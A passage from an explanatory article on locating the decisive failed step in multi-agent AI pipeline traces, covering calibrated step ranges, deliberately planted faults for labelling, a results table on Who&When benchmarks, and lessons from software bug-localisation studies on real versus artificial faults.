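3. It sorts these values and takes one near the 80th percentile as the threshold. With 99 traces, this is the 80th smallest value.
4. In a new failed trace, it keeps the longest beginning whose value does not exceed the threshold.

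Suppose the five steps of the accounts run score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Beginnings of one to five steps then have values of 0.02, 0.06, 0.24, 0.34 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.30, the method returns steps 1 to 3, which include the retriever's forecast.

The guarantee holds because a new trace from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values, so its value has an 80% chance of being among the 80 smallest. This holds even if the language model scores steps badly, but bad scores lead to longer ranges.

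On Who&When, the best method that returned consecutive steps removed 31% of a trace on average at 80% coverage, which would leave about 35 steps to read in a 50-step trace. The scores may contribute little even to this reduction, because the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, and Feng and colleagues found that their filtering methods depended little on the quality of the scorer.

Feng and colleagues also restarted failed runs from the first step in the range. Success rates were slightly higher than when they restarted from the single most suspicious step, but the differences were within one standard deviation.

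Outcome flags aren't enough for calibration, since the second stage needs the decisive step labelled in every trace. The engineer also needs labelled traces that weren't used to choose the method's settings, because the method would look too accurate on the ones that were. If the pipeline or its tasks change, the old threshold may no longer give the promised coverage. The 80% coverage is an average over traces, so it may be lower for a particular kind of failure.

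The guarantee also depends on the rule annotators use to assign blame. If they always blame the planner for vague instructions, the range will usually contain the planner's step, even if another expert would disagree. Feng and colleagues assume one decisive error per trace but suggest extending the guarantee to cover several.

### Planting faults in a chosen component

An engineer can avoid disputes about labels by causing failures deliberately. Feng and colleagues picked a random step in a run, restarted the system from there with an instruction to make a certain kind of error, and labelled that step as decisive if the run failed. They produced 1,200 failed traces for each of four combinations of agent system and mathematics dataset.

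For the accounts pipeline, the engineer could take successful runs, replace a reported figure with a forecast in some of them, and rerun the remaining steps. The engineer should also rerun some of the successful runs from the same point without the change. If 60% of the altered runs fail and 5% of the unaltered ones do, about one in twelve of the failures attributed to the planted fault might have happened anyway. The engineer then tests whether the method can find the altered step without being given its location.

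Planted faults can also test estimates of how often each component errs. If the retriever already errs in 20% of runs and an engineer corrupts its output in a random 10% of runs, its estimated error rate should rise to 28% rather than 30%, because some of the corrupted outputs were already wrong. The estimates for the other components should stay the same. The test has to include altered runs that still succeed, because discarding them would hide the errors that later steps repair.

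AFANet's results suggested, though, that success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. *ReCast* reports step accuracy for both kinds. MASPrism looks for steps to which a language model assigns low probability and uses attention to trace them back to a cause.

| Method | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, hand-built system | *Who&When Pro*, planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
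| MASPrism | 33.9% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ASCon | 26.3% | 21.8% | 82.7% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

MASPrism beat ASCon on the generated teams but was far behind it on the planted faults, where MASPrism did worse than random choice. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since ASCon and ReCast had trained on other planted faults from *Who&When Pro*, whose traces are also short, averaging about six steps. Even so, an engineer who chose a method by its score on planted faults could easily choose the wrong one for natural failures.

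Pearson and colleagues tested this more carefully in software, comparing seven methods of locating bugs on 310 real faults and 2,995 artificial ones, made by altering the statements that the real fixes had changed. They also checked ten earlier claims that one method was better than another. Seven of the claims held up on the artificial faults, though most of the differences were tiny. None held up on the real faults, where four were reversed and the other six differences were not statistically significant.

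One of the methods, Metallaxis, makes small changes to a program and observes which affect the failing tests. It had the best average score on artificial faults but came sixth of the seven on real ones. It usually did well on real faults too, but a few very bad results lowered its average. Pearson and colleagues point out that one small change can often undo an artificial fault, for example by turning a minus sign back into a plus. This makes such faults unusually easy for methods that work by changing the program. Almost none of the real faults could be undone with one such change.

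Planted faults in AI pipelines may similarly favour replay. Restoring the original step in *Who&When Pro* should usually repair the run, but natural failures that build up gradually may have no single step that would repair the run if replaced.

Planted faults are more realistic when they copy mistakes the pipeline has actually made, such as taking a figure from an "Outlook" page. The engineer can plant them in each component in turn and may find, for example, that a method almost never attributes a failure to the planner. The engineer still needs a sample of natural failures to choose between methods. Two people can label the sample independently under a written rule. If they disagree and both answers still seem reasonable after discussion, the test can accept either.
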